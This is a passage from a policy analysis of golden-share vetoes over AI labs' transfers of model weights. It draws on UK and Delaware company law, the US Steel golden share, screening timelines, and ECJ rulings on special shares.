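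A shareholder vote to delete Rolls-Royce's ownership limit has no effect without the minister's consent. But a contract with an outsider can take effect without that consent, because company law protects people who deal with a company without knowing its internal rules.

Under section 40 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, when someone deals with a company in good faith, the directors' power to bind the company is treated as free of any limit in its constitution. The other party need not check whether such a limit exists. The law presumes its good faith, and knowing that the directors were exceeding their powers is not enough by itself to show bad faith. Rolls-Royce's clause on disposals says that the board "shall not exercise its powers" without consent, which is the kind of limit that section 40 sets aside. A foreign company that bought a lab's weights could therefore probably enforce the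 contract, even if it had read the lab's articles. To show bad faith, the government would have to prove something worse, such as that the buyer helped the lab hide the deal.

Section 40 also restricts when the minister can go to court. A shareholder can ask a judge to stop the directors from exceeding their powers, but not once the company is legally obliged to act. Suppose a lab signs a contract in March to deliver a model in June, and the minister finds out in April. The minister may have already lost the right to stop the delivery under the articles, even though the weights are still in the lab. The directors would remain liable to the company for breaking its constitution, but that would do little to help the government.

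Delaware law leaves more room to undo a deal. Under section 124 of its General Corporation Law, a transaction isn't invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it. But a stockholder can sue to stop it, and the court may set aside a contract if that is fair to everyone involved. The court can compensate the other party for its losses, but not for the profits it expected. It is less clear whether the section covers a breach of one stockholder's consent right.

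The wording of the charter may matter more. In *CompoSecure v CardUX* (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court held that if a company's governing agreement declares unapproved contracts void, the company cannot make one valid later by acting as if it were valid. A lower court then found that the approval clause didn't cover the contract, so the contract stood. CompoSecure was a limited liability company, not a corporation, but US Steel's charter uses similar "null and void" language, and a Delaware lab's charter should too.

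In either country, the lab can mostly avoid the problem by writing the veto into its contracts. Its articles could require every agreement that might involve a protected item to include a term that the lab owes nothing until the special shareholder consents. The other party would then have agreed to the limit. The British government can also fall back on the National Security and Investment Act, which makes certain company acquisitions void if the buyer completes them without approval and lets ministers review unnotified asset deals for up to five years. Neither power can recover a copy held in a country that ignores the order.

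### How Washington watches US Steel

US Steel is the best current test of monitoring. In early September 2025 the company told workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying the nearly 800 employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "got wind of the plan", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Invokes ‘Golden Share’ to Block U.S. Steel* (2025). He called the chief executive, David Burritt, and said the president would invoke the golden share. The company reversed its decision.

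The charter required government consent to idle Granite City before June 2027, yet the Journal's account suggests that officials learned of the plan after the workforce did, and only because 800 people in one town knew. A prohibited model license could be harder to detect, since a lab can grant one with only a few executives and lawyers knowing.

The White House and U.S. Steel disagree about what happened. The White House said it blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Transport Topics, 2025), and *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) treated the episode as a use of the share. Burritt denied in January 2026 that the president had vetoed anything, and said the company had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely"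 still an American company*). Both accounts can be true if the threat made a formal refusal unnecessary.

Two months after the episode, Trump named William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the share, and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to be the government's director at US Steel. There appears to be no public report of a formal refusal since then. In June 2026 a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share in its first year. He answered, "A little bit", but indicated that the government had not needed to invoke it (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). He described the approach as "noses in, fingers out" and praised the way Burritt could settle a question in a short call with Lutnick or the president.

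Settling things by telephone is fast, but it leaves no record of what the company asked or what the government accepted. A director like Shapiro would help at a lab because he would read the board papers. But directors owe duties to the company, so the articles should say which information he may pass to the government. He would miss any transfer that managers made without telling the board. The lab should therefore keep a register of every copy of its protected weights held outside its own machines, have an outside auditor check the register against the lab's contracts and access logs, and protect staff who report a transfer to the special shareholder.

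Officials can also find a breach easily and still struggle to prove it. When the American company Cleveland-Cliffs bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2024, it made binding promises to Canada, including one to keep at least the same number of unionised workers for five years. It now plans to lay off up to 500 people. Canadian law excuses investors when factors beyond their control clearly cause the failure, and the company blames weak demand and imports. The union replies that the company's chief executive publicly supported the American tariffs on Canadian steel and claimed to have influenced them (CityNews' *Union calls Stelco layoff rationale ‘disingenuous and contradictory’* (2026)). Since even a promise about headcount can be disputed in this way, a lab's promises should allow very few excuses.

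### What a broad veto costs

Britain's investment-screening timetable is a better guide to how long ordinary reviews take than Nippon Steel's 18-month wait to buy US Steel, which came from the politics of that takeover. British officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in, then another 30 to review it, which they can extend by 45. The full 105 working days come to about five months, and a model that a lab had agreed to share with a partner could be out of date before the lab got an answer.

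**Officials' attention.** Suppose the draft rules in the earlier sections made a lab ask for consent five times a week, for things such as research papers, new hosting sites and customers who run models on their own servers. That lab would make about 250 requests a year, more than two thirds of the number of filings CFIUS assessed for the whole country in 2025. An office that fell behind would either approve requests by default or stop the lab's business, depending on how the articles treated a missed deadline.

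A veto can lower a lab's sale price by removing some possible buyers. If a foreign company would pay $120 billion for a lab and the best domestic buyer $90 billion, and investors see a 50% chance that the minister will refuse the foreign bid, the expected price falls from $120 billion to $105 billion. Early investors would take that into account when they bought shares.

Good evidence on the size of this effect is scarce. An event study measures how a share price reacts to news, but governments usually create special shares when they privatise a company, before its shares have a market price. Rolls-Royce's shares rose 5% on the day the government agreed to drop the cap on total foreign ownership. This suggests that the cap was costly, but it is little evidence about the rest of the special share. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2009) found that government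 control did not reduce the market value of privatised companies in rich countries, but it counted large state shareholdings together with golden shares, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a veto.

US Steel's share price is no better as evidence. It rose 5.1% to $54.85 on the first trading day after the companies signed the national security agreement, just below the $55 Nippon had offered in 2023, because investors expected the takeover to close. Nippon paid the full price despite the government's golden share, but it also promised billions in investment. It evidently thought the government's powers were a burden, because it had wanted them to end after three or four years, which American officials refused (The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger With US Steel*).

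In April 2026 U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, called the government's golden share "fantastic" and said it had not altered the company's strategy. He said the fixed investment deadline gave him more certainty than he had when the company's shares traded publicly (Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026)). But he needs the government's consent, so he has reason to speak well of it. Academics who study labour relations were less positive, and some expected the company's union negotiations to move more slowly because so many decisions were subject to federal review (Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026)). The company and the union nevertheless reached a tentative contract in November, about four months after talks began.

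A president who can stop a plant closure may take the blame for allowing one. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share had put Trump in a bind. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted in Portside, thought that it could give the union real bargaining power under a consistently pro-union president but was "a wild card" under one who was not. The union apparently preferred to rely on its own contract. It said that the $4.5 billion of investment in the new contract gave workers more security than the national security agreement alone (WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026)).

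The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the US executive branch can already punish an AI company without meeting a threshold, publishing its reasons or facing an appeal, and that a president could use this power against a model he considered "too woke". That criticism would apply in full to a clause as open-ended as QinetiQ's. A veto over transfers wouldn't, however, leave officials to choose which technical solutions get developed, as R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues government co-ownership would.

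### Broad triggers and narrow grounds for refusal

A broad definition is useful because companies plan around narrow rules. AMD's Chinese venture, ByteDance's 19.9% stake and Nvidia's deal with Groq each fell just outside a rule that might otherwise have applied. A broad definition is also safer because a missed transfer of weights is permanent, while an unnecessary review delays a lab by some weeks. This second reason weakens as a model ages, because a copy of a three-year-old model may be worth little more than models anyone can download.

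A veto can be broad in which deals the company must bring to the government or in the grounds on which the government may refuse them, and drafters can set the two separately. Two judgments that the European Court of Justice gave on the same day in June 2002 show the difference. The court ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which required the minister's approval for any shareholding above certain thresholds without giving investors precise criteria for refusal. It upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies, which required notice of any sale, pledge or change of use of the main pipelines. The Belgian minister could object only to protect the country's energy interests, within a strict time limit and with written reasons that a court could review.

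EU law doesn't govern a British or American special share, but the Belgian design suits a lab. The consent triggers could stay as broad as they are in the draft clauses, but the special shareholder could refuse consent only if a particular recipient would gain a capability that endangered national security. Jobs, prices and a model's political opinions would not be valid grounds. The special shareholder would have to give written reasons, and an independent panel could hear appeals, in private if the reasons relied on secret intelligence.

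Standing permissions would remove most of the 250 requests. If they covered four in five, the office would have about one request a week left to decide. Only written, dated consent should count, so that neither side could later claim that a phone call had settled the matter.
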